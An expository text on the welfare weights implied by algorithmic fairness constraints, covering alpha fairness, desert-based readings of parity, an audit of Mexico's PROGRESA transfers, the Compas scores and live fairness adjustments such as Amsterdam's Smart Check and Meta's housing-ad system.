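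Egalitarian and prioritarian weights both favour the worse off, but they respond differently when someone else's position changes. Consider a planner who maximises

W = U_A + U_B − (γ/2)(U_A − U_B)²

where U_A and U_B are the average utilities of two equally large groups and γ sets how much the gap matters. An extra unit counts for 1 − γ(U_A − U_B) in group A and 1 + γ(U_A − U_B) in group B. With γ at 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the weights are 0.8 and 1.2, which again gives a ratio of 1.5.

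If A becomes richer and B stays the same, an egalitarian planner raises B's weight. A prioritarian planner lowers A's weight but leaves B's alone, because B is no worse off than before. An analyst can infer only the ratios between weights from decisions, and so needs a third group, C, to tell the two planners apart. B's weight relative to C's usually depends on how well off A is if the planner is egalitarian, but not if the planner is prioritarian. When the gap exceeds 1/γ, the egalitarian planner's weight on A becomes negative, which makes the planner open to the levelling-down objection.

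Strict parity constraints are egalitarian too, but they set the weights at whatever values close the gap, regardless of the loss in welfare. One example is equalized odds, which requires selection rates to be equal across groups among the qualified and among the unqualified. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* proves that this is equivalent to equal expected utility across groups for people with the same outcome y. The proof assumes that each combination of decision and outcome has the same utility in every group, and that selection changes the utility of both the qualified and the unqualified.

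### Alpha fairness

Alpha fairness places the utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin views on a single scale. The planner maximises

W = Σ u_i^(1−α) / (1−α)

or Σ log(u_i) when α is 1. All utilities must be positive. The weight on a small gain to person i is the derivative of W with respect to u_i:

w_i = u_i^(−α)

When α is 0, everybody's weight is 1 and the planner is a utilitarian. When α is 1, someone with half as much utility as another person gets twice the weight, and when α is 2, four times. As α grows without limit, the planner's choices approach maximin. Ahmad and Stern's weights on Indian households have the same form, with spending per head in place of utility and e in place of α.

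Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, list four conditions that, together with continuity, lead to this family of functions:

- Monotonicity: if everyone is better off, welfare is higher.
- Symmetry: welfare depends on the levels of utility and not on who has them.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: people whose utility is the same under two options don't affect the choice between them.
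- Independence of common scale: multiplying everyone's utility by the same number doesn't change the ranking of options.

They write the exponent itself as α, so their α is one minus the α used here.

Heidari and colleagues justify these measures with Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which the person choosing a model imagines being one of the people it will affect, without knowing which. A risk-averse person will then care about both the average benefit and the chance of ending up with very little. In one of their examples, a model gives all five people a benefit of 0.8, while another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A moderately risk-averse person behind the veil prefers the unequal model. Maximin favours the equal one because its lowest benefit is 0.02 higher. This is an extreme position, since an alpha-fair planner would choose the equal model only if α were about 65 or more.

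They also trained classifiers on the Compas data that were required to reach a minimum level of this welfare measure. As they raised the minimum, the gaps in error rates between racial groups shrank. This is partly because a high enough minimum forces the classifier to give nearly everyone the favourable label. The effect on demographic parity was less regular.

Their benefit measure also shows how a theory of justice can enter through the utilities instead of the weights. They assign a benefit of 1 to anyone the classifier labels correctly, 1.5 to someone who gets a better label than their outcome warrants, and 0 to someone who gets a worse one. The measure therefore treats a person who is correctly refused as just as well off as one who is correctly approved. An analyst who looked only at the weights would miss this judgement about desert.

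### From a group ratio to α

If everyone in a group has the same utility, the ratio of two groups' weights is (u_A/u_B)^α. Solving for α gives

α = log(w_B/w_A) / log(u_A/u_B)

If members of A have twice the utility of members of B, demographic parity's ratio of 1.5 corresponds to an α of about 0.58, and equal opportunity's ratio of 1.31 to an α of about 0.39. Both are below 1, the α that would double B's weight. Predictive parity's ratio of 0.67 corresponds to an α of about −0.58, which no prioritarian could accept because a negative α gives extra priority to the better off.

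The result is sensitive to the assumed utilities. If A's members were only 10% better off than B's, a ratio of 1.5 would require an α of about 4.3. The result also depends on the zero point. Adding 1 to everyone's utility changes levels of 2 and 1 to 3 and 2, which raises α from 0.58 to 1 even though the gap between the groups stays the same. An analyst who reports a value of α should therefore say what a utility of zero means.

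The formula also holds only when selection changes a person's utility by a small amount. The weight u^(−α) applies to the first part of a gain and falls as the person becomes better off. Suppose that repaying a loan adds a full unit, which takes a member of B from 1 to 2 and a member of A from 2 to 3. Much of B's gain then carries a lower weight, so demographic parity requires an α of about 0.76 instead of 0.58.

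For large benefits, it is safer to compare the whole increase in welfare from selecting each person. If b_i is a person's utility without selection and a_i is the selection benefit, this increase is

[(b_i + a_i)^(1−α) − b_i^(1−α)] / (1−α)

and the planner selects people in order of its size. In the example with Carla and David, where David's starting utility is 1 and Elena's is 8, the planner makes the lender's choice at any α above about 0.72. The decisions therefore set a lower limit on α but don't determine its value.

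### When an alpha-fair planner would choose parity

A planner who maximises an alpha-fair function doesn't need to know anyone's group. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, count this as an advantage because nobody has to decide which groups to protect. (This is Violet Chen; Hu's co-author is Yiling Chen.) In their mortgage example, people dislike bias largely because it harms those already disadvantaged, so Chen and Hooker recommend pursuing a fair distribution of welfare directly. They expect greater parity between groups to follow in many cases.

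Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use alpha fairness to assess the parity constraints. They object that these constraints ignore the welfare consequences of decisions and that they often conflict, with no convincing reason to choose one over another. They work out the alpha-fair selection and compare it with each constraint. Alpha fairness can justify demographic parity or equalized odds under certain conditions, but it often requires departing from both. They find predictive parity of limited use.

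The lending example shows how narrow the conditions for demographic parity can be. Suppose again that members of A have twice the utility of members of B, and that a loan adds a small amount to the utility of anyone who repays it. For different overall approval rates, the table gives the α at which equal approval rates for A and B are best, and the rates that a planner with a fixed α of 0.58 would choose for each group.

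| Share of applicants approved | α that justifies parity | Approved in A, α = 0.58 | Approved in B, α = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.42 | 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.70 | 62% | 58% |
| 80% | 1.17 | 86% | 74% |

The same planner gives B more than an equal share when loans are scarce and less when they are plentiful. With few loans, all the successful applicants are very likely to repay, so the two groups' marginal borrowers differ proportionally little in their chances of repaying, and the planner favors B because of its greater need. With many loans, the planner compares A's applicants with members of B who will probably default. Demographic parity matches a fixed degree of priority for the worse off at only one approval rate, so a regulator who requires it at every rate is acting on some other principle.

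Equalized odds is easiest to justify when there are enough loans for everyone who would benefit. Suppose the lender can identify the 600 good payers in A and the 400 in B, and that only they gain from a loan. With 1,000 loans, the best policy at any α is to approve every good payer and refuse every defaulter, so equalized odds holds. With only 800 loans, a planner with a positive α approves all 400 good payers in B and 400 of the 600 in A, because those in B are worse off. The approval rates among good payers are then 100% in B and 67% in A, which violates equalized odds.

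In both cases, everyone the lender approves repays, so predictive parity holds. It would hold no matter how few people from B the lender approved, as in Kasy and Abebe's hiring example. In the original lending example, where prediction was imperfect, requiring predictive parity moved loans to the better-off group.

### Desert and equality of opportunity

Alpha fairness can account for desert only through how the analyst measures utility. By contrast, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) make desert central to their reading of parity constraints in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. They divide whatever affects a person's position into circumstances, such as race or family background, and "effort", meaning everything that society may hold the person accountable for. Equality of opportunity requires that people with the same effort have the same prospects,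 whatever their circumstances.

In their model, a person deserves a certain utility because of their effort and receives another from the classifier's decision. The difference is the person's advantage, and the classifier should distribute it in the same way in every group among equally deserving people. Each parity constraint then follows from a particular assumption about desert:

- Demographic parity follows if everybody is equally deserving.
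- Equalized odds follows if the recorded outcome y measures desert, so that everyone who repaid deserves the same.
- Predictive value parity follows if the classifier's own prediction measures desert and the outcome y is what benefits the person. This constraint extends predictive parity to the people the classifier rejects.

Heidari and colleagues call the principle behind the first two constraints Rawlsian. The principle is Rawls's view of fair competition for positions. It is separate from the maximin rule that economists also name after him, and a system can satisfy one while violating the other.

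They trace predictive value parity to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off through bad luck. Following the economist John Roemer, they measure effort by a person's rank within their own group, because a person does not control the group's overall level. For example, suppose two women, Alice and Anna, have five and three years of education, and two men, Ben and Bob, have seven and five. An employer who compares absolute levels should treat Alice and Bob alike, but one who compares ranks should treat Alice and Ben alike, because each is the better educated of their sex.

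Demographic parity can also satisfy Roemer's criterion. In the lending example, it approves the top half of each group by repayment probability, so an applicant's chance of a loan depends only on their rank within the group. Someone who thinks that A's higher repayment probabilities come from unearned advantages could therefore defend the cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4 on grounds of desert. A critic who treats repayment probability itself as the measure of merit would object that the lender refuses an applicant from A at 0.55 and approves one from B at 0.45. Welfare weights cannot resolve this disagreement about how to measure merit.

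The assumptions about desert are often doubtful. Heidari and colleagues warn that recorded outcomes may reflect past injustice, in which case equalized odds treats the results of that injustice as deserved. They defend treating a prediction as desert, which seems even odder, by pointing out that the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they create, whether or not they crash. Their best example for predictive value parity is an online course that tells students whether they are likely to pass an exam. The students care about passing, and the prediction depends on how they have studied. Lending is a poor fit because the prediction determines whether the applicant gets the loan.

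These readings give conditions that the decisions should meet, not weights. To turn a condition into weights, the analyst has to solve for the multiplier as before. The moral assumption explains why the planner accepts the constraint, and the resulting ratio of weights measures how much redistribution the constraint requires in a particular population.

### Reasons that utilities leave out

Tax economists have tried to put such reasons directly into the weights. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, start from the weights instead of deriving them from a social welfare function. The weights apply to money, as in most tax studies, but they may also depend on facts that have no effect on a person's utility. Saez and Stantcheva evaluate a small tax reform by multiplying each person's gain or loss in money by that person's weight and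 adding up the results.

One version of the weights reflects a view about desert by giving the usual weight to people who cannot work and zero weight to people who would work if benefits were less generous. A utilitarian cannot distinguish between these two groups when they have the same income.

Another version represents equality of opportunity by giving a weight of 1 to people from disadvantaged backgrounds and 0 to everyone else. Saez and Stantcheva calibrate it with American data, defining a disadvantaged background as having parents with below-median incomes. People with that background make up 16.5% of the top 0.1% of earners, so the average weight on this group is about a third of the population average. A utilitarian who assumes logarithmic utility would give the group a weight below 2% of the population average. The top tax rate is therefore 47% with the equality-of-opportunity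 weights, compared with 56% with the utilitarian ones.

Their account of horizontal equity, the principle that the state should treat like people alike, bears more directly on parity constraints. If a tax system treats two groups differently, the group facing the higher rate gets all the weight, so the different treatment is acceptable only if it benefits that group. Under demographic parity, the lender holds members of A to a higher cut-off. Anyone who considers applicants with the same repayment probability to be alike would put all the weight on A, which is nearly the opposite of what demographic parity implies, and would reject the separate cut-offs unless they helped A.

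In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, Sher (2021) proves that this flexibility leads to circular rankings whenever the generalised weights lack a structure like the utilitarian one. The planner may prefer policy B to A and C to B, but also A to C.

Suppose, for example, that a planner gives a weight of 2 to whichever of Ana and Ben has the higher merit score and a weight of 1 to the other. A change in the scoring formula can reverse their ranking without affecting their welfare. While Ana's score is higher, the planner approves a reform that gives Ana $1 and costs Ben $1.50. The formula then changes so that Ben's score is higher, and the planner approves undoing the reform. Restoring the old formula returns everything to where it started, even though the planner judged two of the four changes to be improvements and the other two had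 no effect on welfare.

Weights that depend on something no policy can change, such as family background, avoid this problem because the planner maximises the same weighted sum throughout. The problem can arise when weights depend on a classifier's predictions, since retraining the classifier can change who counts as deserving.

Sher concludes that economists may have to give up the Pareto principle if they want to include broader values. Suppose that each person is equally well off under either of two policies, but one policy is fairer. A planner who respects people's indifference has to rank the policies equally, so fairness can never count in itself. Implied welfare weights have the same limit, so they cannot represent a right to equal treatment or the view that a gap is bad even if it harms nobody.

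### Weight attached to a group

Suppose an applicant from A and an applicant from B have the same utility, the same selection benefit and a repayment probability of 0.5. Under demographic parity, the lender approves the one from B and refuses the one from A. A utilitarian, a prioritarian and a maximin planner would all be indifferent between them, because each theory satisfies the symmetry condition and ignores group membership. Converting a ratio of 1.5 into an α of 0.58 avoided this problem only by assuming that everyone in A was twice as well off as everyone in B.

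A prioritarian can still use group membership as evidence of disadvantage. Suppose each applicant's utility is either 1 or 2, α is 1, and the lender cannot observe utility. The weights are then 1 for the worse off and 0.5 for the better off. If 80% of B's applicants and 20% of A's are worse off, the average weight is 0.9 in B and 0.6 in A, a ratio of 1.5. Saez and Stantcheva likewise average individual weights over people whom the tax system cannot tell apart.

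This justification is testable. If the lender obtains data on applicants' wealth, poor applicants in both groups should receive the extra weight and prosperous members of B should lose it. If B's relative weight stays at 1.5 among equally well-off applicants, group membership isn't serving as a proxy for disadvantage.

Some researchers instead treat inequality between groups as a concern in its own right. *First-See-Then-Design* defines fairness through a planner's utility that depends on an egalitarian or Rawlsian comparison of the groups. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) applies alpha fairness twice, first within each group to give it a score and then across the groups' scores. When α is between 0 and 1, a person's weight is u_i^(−α) times the group's score raised to the power −α. Suppose that α is 0.5 and two people both have a utility of 4.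 The first shares a group with one person who has 16, and the second shares a group with one person who has 1. The groups' scores are 12 and 6, so the second person gets about 1.4 times as much weight as the first.

If the scores are totals rather than averages, members of smaller groups also get extra weight, even when everyone is equally well off. Applying maximin to groups is harsher because it gives no weight to even the poorest members of the better-off group. Defenders of these measures need a reason to care about groups beyond the welfare of the people in them.

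Past injustice is one possible reason to give members of group B extra weight. Saez and Stantcheva's definition allows a weight to depend on a person's history, although their closest example is family background. On this view, the extra weight should depend on who suffered the injustice and its effects. A recent immigrant in group B whose family never suffered the discrimination would have a weaker claim, while a wealthy member whose family did suffer it might still have one.

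Parity constraints match this pattern only loosely, because the weights they imply depend on current repayment rates. When B's repayment probabilities improved in the earlier example, the ratio under demographic parity fell from 1.5 to 1.22. That makes sense if the gap in repayment is the harm that needs correcting. But if B's members are owed compensation for something else, such as land or wages that others took from them, an improvement in their repayment rates doesn't reduce what they are owed.

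## Estimating the weights of a system in use

The examples so far assume that each person's selection benefit is known. An auditor of a real system has to estimate it before working out the welfare weights. Björkegren and colleagues did both for PROGRESA, a programme that began paying cash to poor Mexican households in 1997. PROGRESA had no parity constraint, but officials chose recipients much as a lender does, by ranking households with a formula based on their characteristics.

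### Mexico's cash transfers

Transfers averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. To decide who received them, officials first classified households in poor villages as poor or not poor by income per head. They then built a poverty score that approximated this classification using a wider set of facts, such as household structure, occupation, housing and indigenous language.

The first stage of the audit is to estimate how much each household gained. This was possible because the government introduced PROGRESA gradually and chose at random which villages went first. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in 1998 and 186 in 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compared the two groups on three outcomes: consumption per person, sick days among children up to five, and school days missed by older children. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16%, reduced sickness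 by 0.165 days per child and made little difference to school attendance. Their regression let these effects vary with household characteristics, so it predicted separate effects for each household. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

The second stage is to find the weights that best explain the ranking, given those gains. Including household i adds the following to social welfare:

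ΔS_i = ω_i (β_c Δc_i + β_h Δh_i + β_s Δs_i + 1)

Here ω_i is the household's welfare weight, and Δc_i, Δh_i and Δs_i are the predicted effects on log consumption, sick days and missed school days. The β terms set how much each effect matters, and the 1 is the value of receiving the transfer apart from those effects.

In the model, a household that adds more to welfare is more likely to rank higher. If one household adds 2 and another adds 1, the first ranks ahead with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. Björkegren and colleagues compared each of 7,767 households in this way with all those ranked below it, then searched for the values of ω and β that made the actual ranking most likely.

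In the model, the weights depend on the five characteristics in the table. The coefficients are in logs, so a coefficient of −0.174 multiplies a household's weight by e^−0.174, or about 0.84. The first column of numbers comes from fitting the model without the estimated gains, so it shows which households ranked higher but not why.

| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' answers, 2023 |
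|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

PROGRESA's ranking strongly favoured indigenous households, but they also gained much more from the money, which more than accounts for their higher rank. Their implied weight is about 16% lower than that of otherwise similar households (95% confidence interval 4% to 20% lower). A planner with equal weights would have given them even more priority, with a coefficient of 1.987 instead of 0.606.

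An earlier draft of the paper stated that the programme gave indigenous households a lower weight. The published version concludes that it did not give them a higher weight and, if anything, gave them a lower one. This caution is justified because the sign of the estimate depends on modelling choices. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logs, or used only each household's eligibility instead of its full rank, the estimated weight became positive, though it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking suggested. The results therefore more firmly support the conclusion that much of the priority for indigenous households reflects larger gains.

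The other weights favour poorer, larger and less educated households. Doubling a household's income lowers its weight by about 12%, and each additional member raises it by about 11%. The weight is about half as large if the household head finished middle school. The income weights, whose exponent is only 0.19, have the same form as Ahmad and Stern's for India. But Ahmad and Stern applied their weights to money. This model measures consumption in logs, so a peso of consumption already counts for more in a poor household.

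The β terms show how PROGRESA valued different outcomes. About 55% of the estimated value comes from the transfer itself, 45% from higher consumption and less than 1% from health and schooling. Households decide for themselves how to use the money, so the extra value on consumption means the policy valued consumption more than they did. One possible reason, suggested in VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), is that officials worried that parents spent too little on their children.

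Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 to compare these values with public opinion. They describe the answers as similar to the implied weights, except that residents favoured indigenous households. The similarity is mostly in direction, since residents gave educated households only about 6% less weight, and their weights on income and household size were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The score the government adopted in 2003 was closer to the survey on both income and indigenous status.

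Using the residents' priorities would have changed who received the money, moving Indigenous households up sharply, but would have raised average consumption by only about 1.4%.

### Auditing the effects of an algorithm

Kasy and Abebe propose an audit that works in the other direction. The auditor chooses a measure of welfare or inequality and estimates how replacing one algorithm with another would change it. The steps are:

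1. Choose the outcome that matters to people, the measure, and the population it covers.
2. Calculate how much each person's outcome adds to or subtracts from the measure. Statisticians call this the influence function.
3. Estimate how being selected changes that contribution for people with given features.
4. Work out how much the new algorithm changes each person's chance of selection.
5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4, average them, and scale the average by the share of the population that the algorithm covers.

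Suppose the measure is the variance of incomes, in thousands of dollars, and the population has a mean of 30 and a variance of 100. A loan would raise one applicant's income from 20 to 24. The applicant's contribution is (20 − 30)² − 100 = 0 without the loan and (24 − 30)² − 100 = −64 with it. If a new algorithm raises the chance of approval from 30% to 80%, the expected change is −32. The auditor then scales this by such applicants' share of the population, to avoid mistaking a large change among applicants for a large change in society. If they are a tenth of applicants, and applicants are 1% of the population, the variance falls by only 0.032.

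The calculation also gives a welfare weight. The loan adds 4 to the applicant's income and changes the contribution by −64, or −16 per unit of income, so a planner who wants less variance would give the applicant a weight of 16. This weight comes from the measure the auditor chose. To find the weights an existing algorithm implies, the auditor would instead put the estimated gains into the bounds described earlier.

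The procedure is an approximation that works best for small changes to an algorithm, because a large change would shift the mean and variance used in step 2.

Kasy and Abebe illustrated their argument with the Compas risk scores, which run from 1 to 10. They treated a score above 4 as high and compared three scenarios. In the first, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. The second used the actual scores. In the third, everyone who reoffended within two years got a 10 and everyone else got a 1, as if the tool predicted perfectly.

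| Scenario | High scorers who reoffended (Black, white) | Mean jail time in days (Black, white) | Gap in days | Interquartile range, all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-adjusted scores | 67%, 55% | 49.1, 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
| Actual scores | 64%, 60% | 53.0, 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 65.9, 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 |

Predictive parity improves at each step, as the gap in reoffending rates falls from 12 percentage points to 4 and then to zero. Inequality in jail time rises overall, but the two steps have different effects. Removing the race adjustment nearly doubles the gap between Black and white defendants and hardly affects the overall spread. Perfect prediction leaves the racial gap about the same but more than doubles the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It also lengthens average jail time by about 13 days in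 both groups. (These figures leave out any benefit to people whom the defendants might have harmed.)

These results depend on a causal assumption that Kasy and Abebe call strong. Among defendants with the same race, sex, age, criminal record and charge, the score must be unrelated to anything else that affects jail time. If defendants without stable housing get higher scores, and judges would hold them longer whatever their score, the estimated effect of the score would include the effect of housing. The analysis also assumes that judges would respond to adjusted or perfect scores as they do to the current ones.

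### Fairness adjustments in live systems

Few organisations publish what happened to each group after they adjusted a working system for fairness. The evaluations below report error rates, audience sizes or waiting times, but not implied welfare weights. Nobody appears to have published such weights for a parity constraint in use.

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for its staff to investigate for errors or fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses results that the city calculated for the journalists. The first version of the model wrongly flagged about 18% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 14% of those with it. The city chose to equalise these shares so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly.

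Its denominator was all applicants in a group, as in Valdrighi and colleagues' measure of average harm. Equal shares therefore mean equal average harm only if a needless investigation hurts people in each group equally. The city rejected predictive parity, which would have shown the opposite bias, against Dutch nationals. Among flagged applicants, 40% of Dutch nationals and 33% of others had done nothing that warranted investigation.

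The city then reweighted its training data by nationality, much as in the lending example. When it tested the new model on past applications, most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. But the gap widened for full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The Municipality of Amsterdam said in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than its staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

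In a live pilot in mid-2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations mostly increased, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old procedure. Men and non-Dutch applicants did better relative to women and Dutch nationals. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

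Nobody can say how much of this reversal the reweighting caused, because the model completely replaced the old procedure during the pilot, leaving no comparison group. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags partly to too low a threshold. More than half the applications in the training data warranted investigation, but staff had flagged about 7% of recipients in practice.

Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to make the people shown each housing ad resemble the eligible audience in sex and estimated race. Its advertising system adjusts the advertiser's bids to show an ad more often to a group that has seen too little of it, or less often to a group that has seen too much. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 pairs of ads that were identical except for this adjustment.

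In all 18 pairs of ads that tested for racial mismatch between the actual and eligible audiences, the mismatch was above 10% without the adjustment and below 10% with it. But the adjusted ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost advertisers 12% more per person reached. Four of the six pairs that used an ad for a hair product showed levelling down, since the adjusted ad reached fewer people in both groups. The two ads in each pair ran on separate audiences, so differences in competition from other advertisers may explain part of any single result.

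Imana and colleagues also tested an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. If Meta could have used this alternative, its actual outcome was Pareto-dominated for users and advertisers, so no set of positive weights on their welfare would justify that outcome.

The settlement's measure is also a poor guide to who benefits, because it counts the times an ad is shown instead of the people who see it. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

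Doctors in the United States used to include race in the formula that estimates kidney function, and transplant centres later had to recalculate Black patients' waiting times without it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one centre were credited with an average of 2.7 more years of waiting time. Another 104 gained nothing because they lacked the necessary laboratory records, so the benefit depended on paperwork as well as on past disadvantage. Donated kidneys are scarce, so a full account would also need to cover the patients who moved down the list.

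Tests on stored data suggest that Amsterdam's difficulty isn't unusual. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one standard adjustment to models in eight domains. The adjustment reduced the disparity in nine of the 14 cases where it was initially large, but increased it in three of the four where the model was already nearly fair.

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tried six adjustments on a research model built from 168,550 student records at a Canadian college. Flagged students get help from an adviser, so the harm is in not being flagged, unlike in Amsterdam, where a flag is harmful. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them directed help to groups already ahead, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

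### What can mislead the auditor

An auditor who leaves out an important outcome will mistake the policy's effects on it for welfare weights. Björkegren and colleagues assume that PROGRESA either had no effect on outcomes they didn't measure or that the policy placed no value on them. When they dropped consumption from the analysis, the implied weights moved close to the raw ranking, and the apparent favouritism towards indigenous households returned. The estimates could also be distorted because families may have invested some of the money for the future and recipients shared some of it with neighbours. The experiment could measure the average effect on neighbours but not whether some recipients shared more than others.

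Officials may also have reasons that aren't recorded in the data. Suppose a policymaker wants to help the neediest households and doesn't care how they spend the money. If needy households spend more on food, an analyst who can't observe need may conclude that the policymaker values food consumption and counts everybody equally. Similarly, if an agency discriminates by race but the analyst only lets weights depend on income, the estimated weights may look like a preference for certain incomes. Björkegren and colleagues therefore recommend including characteristics that may raise concerns about bias, as well as those officials are supposed to consider.

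The choice of groups can hide a disparity even in an audit that doesn't model welfare. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, which had not applied a fairness adjustment. Men and women had nearly equal outcomes overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries the agency shortlisted women at 79% of the men's rate. Estimating a single weight for all women would hide this difference.

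Auditors often cannot estimate selection benefits from the available records. In Barcelona, the agency didn't record whom its search software had left out, and it didn't systematically track what happened to candidates after shortlisting. An auditor could compare shortlisting rates but could not tell how much a place on the shortlist benefited a candidate. Similarly, a lender's records show whether approved borrowers repaid but not how refused applicants would have fared with a loan.

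A randomised pilot is the most reliable way to fill such gaps. Without one, the auditor has to assume, as Kasy and Abebe did, that the recorded features capture everything relevant, or use estimates from similar programmes elsewhere. VoxDev suggests that civil society groups could audit a policy without the government's permission, but they would still need estimates of its effects. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, observing more of the ranking made the estimated weights much more precise, but only when the sample used to estimate the effects was large enough.

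Even accurate weights describe decisions without revealing the motives behind them. PROGRESA's officials were trying to identify poor households, and their procedure didn't require them to judge that an indigenous family's welfare counted for less. The lower weight could arise because the score measured poverty and ignored how much more indigenous households would gain. Kasy and Abebe interpret implied weights as a measure of people's effective power, an interpretation that doesn't require anyone to have intended the weights.

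Amsterdam's pilot shows the danger of inferring intentions from a model's results. The city wanted to treat nationalities equally throughout the pilot, but its first model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants and its second wrongly flagged more Dutch ones. An auditor who treated each result as a preference would conclude that officials had first favoured Dutch nationals and then non-Dutch nationals.

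## Choosing between a fairness constraint and explicit welfare weights

For any one set of applicants, a regulator can often get the same decisions from a parity constraint as from explicit welfare weights. In the lending example, a lender that must approve equal shares of groups A and B sets cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4. A planner who makes the same number of loans and gives each member of B 1.5 times the weight of a member of A sets the same cut-offs. The two policies lead to different decisions when the applicants change, because the constraint keeps the groups' approval rates equal and lets the implied weights vary, while explicit weights stay fixed and let the approval rates vary.

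### When the population changes

Suppose B's repayment probabilities improve to range from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of 0 to 0.8, while A's still range from 0.2 to 1. The table compares three policies that each produce 1,125 loans.

| Policy after B improves | Cut-offs (A, B) | Approved in A | Approved in B | Lender's value | Weight of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.5, 0.5 | 62.5% | 50% | 256.3 | 1 |
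| Demographic parity | 0.55, 0.45 | 56.25% | 56.25% | 253.1 | 1.22 |
| Fixed weight of 1.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 50% | 62.5% | 243.8 | 1.5 |

Parity now requires a smaller adjustment, so B's relative weight falls from 1.5 to 1.22. The planner with fixed weights keeps approving everyone in B above 0.4, and B's approval rate rises above A's.

If a recession instead reduced B's probabilities to between 0 and 0.6, parity would move the cut-offs to about 0.66 and 0.34, making both approval rates 43% and raising B's relative weight to 1.92. If the cut-offs stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, the lender would approve 50% of A but 33% of B. Parity protects B's share of the loans when its members' prospects get worse and limits that share when they improve.

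Under parity, an applicant's chances also depend on how many people apply from each group. When A had three times as many applicants as B in the earlier example, parity led to cut-offs of 0.55 for A and 0.35 for B. A planner with fixed weights and a fixed cost per loan would have left them at 0.6 and 0.4.

Explicit weights can vary, because a planner can commit to a formula for them. Suppose the planner uses alpha fairness with an α of 0.58, which produced the ratio of 1.5 when A's members had twice the utility of B's. If B's utility rises to three quarters of A's, the ratio falls to 1.18. That is close to what parity implies after B's improvement, but the planner lowers B's weight because B's members are better off, whereas parity lowers it because they are more likely to repay. If they became more reliable borrowers without becoming better off, only parity would reduce their weight.

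### Fairness and welfare as rival standards

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues for judging algorithms by welfare, starting with two imaginary decisions. In the first, a company promotes the employees who an algorithm predicts will add most to profits. It passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no bias, since the algorithm maximises profits as intended. In the second, a university sets a lower predicted-grade cut-off for underrepresented minorities, and an auditor concludes that this is biased against a rejected white applicant.

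Both experts use what Kasy calls the fairness paradigm, which defines bias as a departure from a legitimate objective of the decision-maker, such as profit. The welfare paradigm is instead based on how a promotion or a university place affects the people who receive it, and it usually gives more weight to people who are worse off. Kasy argues that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests, because they allow any inequality that differences in merit can explain.

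A mathematical result supports this argument. Let R be the profit per applicant that a decision-maker loses by not knowing everyone's merit perfectly, and let w be the cost of selecting someone, where a good choice is worth 1 and a bad one 0. Kasy proves that the gap between two groups' selection rates among the qualified is at most

R / min(w, 1 − w) × (1/s_A + 1/s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the shares of all applicants who are qualified members of each group. In the original lending example, w is 0.5 and these shares are 0.3 and 0.2. If the lender misjudged 2% of applicants, R would be 0.01 and the gap could be at most 17 percentage points. If it misjudged 0.2%, the limit would be 1.7 points. With perfect knowledge, the lender would satisfy equal opportunity and predictive parity exactly while approving 60% of A and 40% of B.

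A lender pursuing profit can still violate these constraints. The unconstrained lender in the example makes as much profit as its information allows, but approves 78% of good payers in A and 61% in B. Its information is too imperfect for the formula to set a useful limit. Equal opportunity can therefore restrict a real lender considerably. Kasy's argument becomes stronger as prediction improves, because the constraint then restricts the lender less, however unequal the approval rates are.

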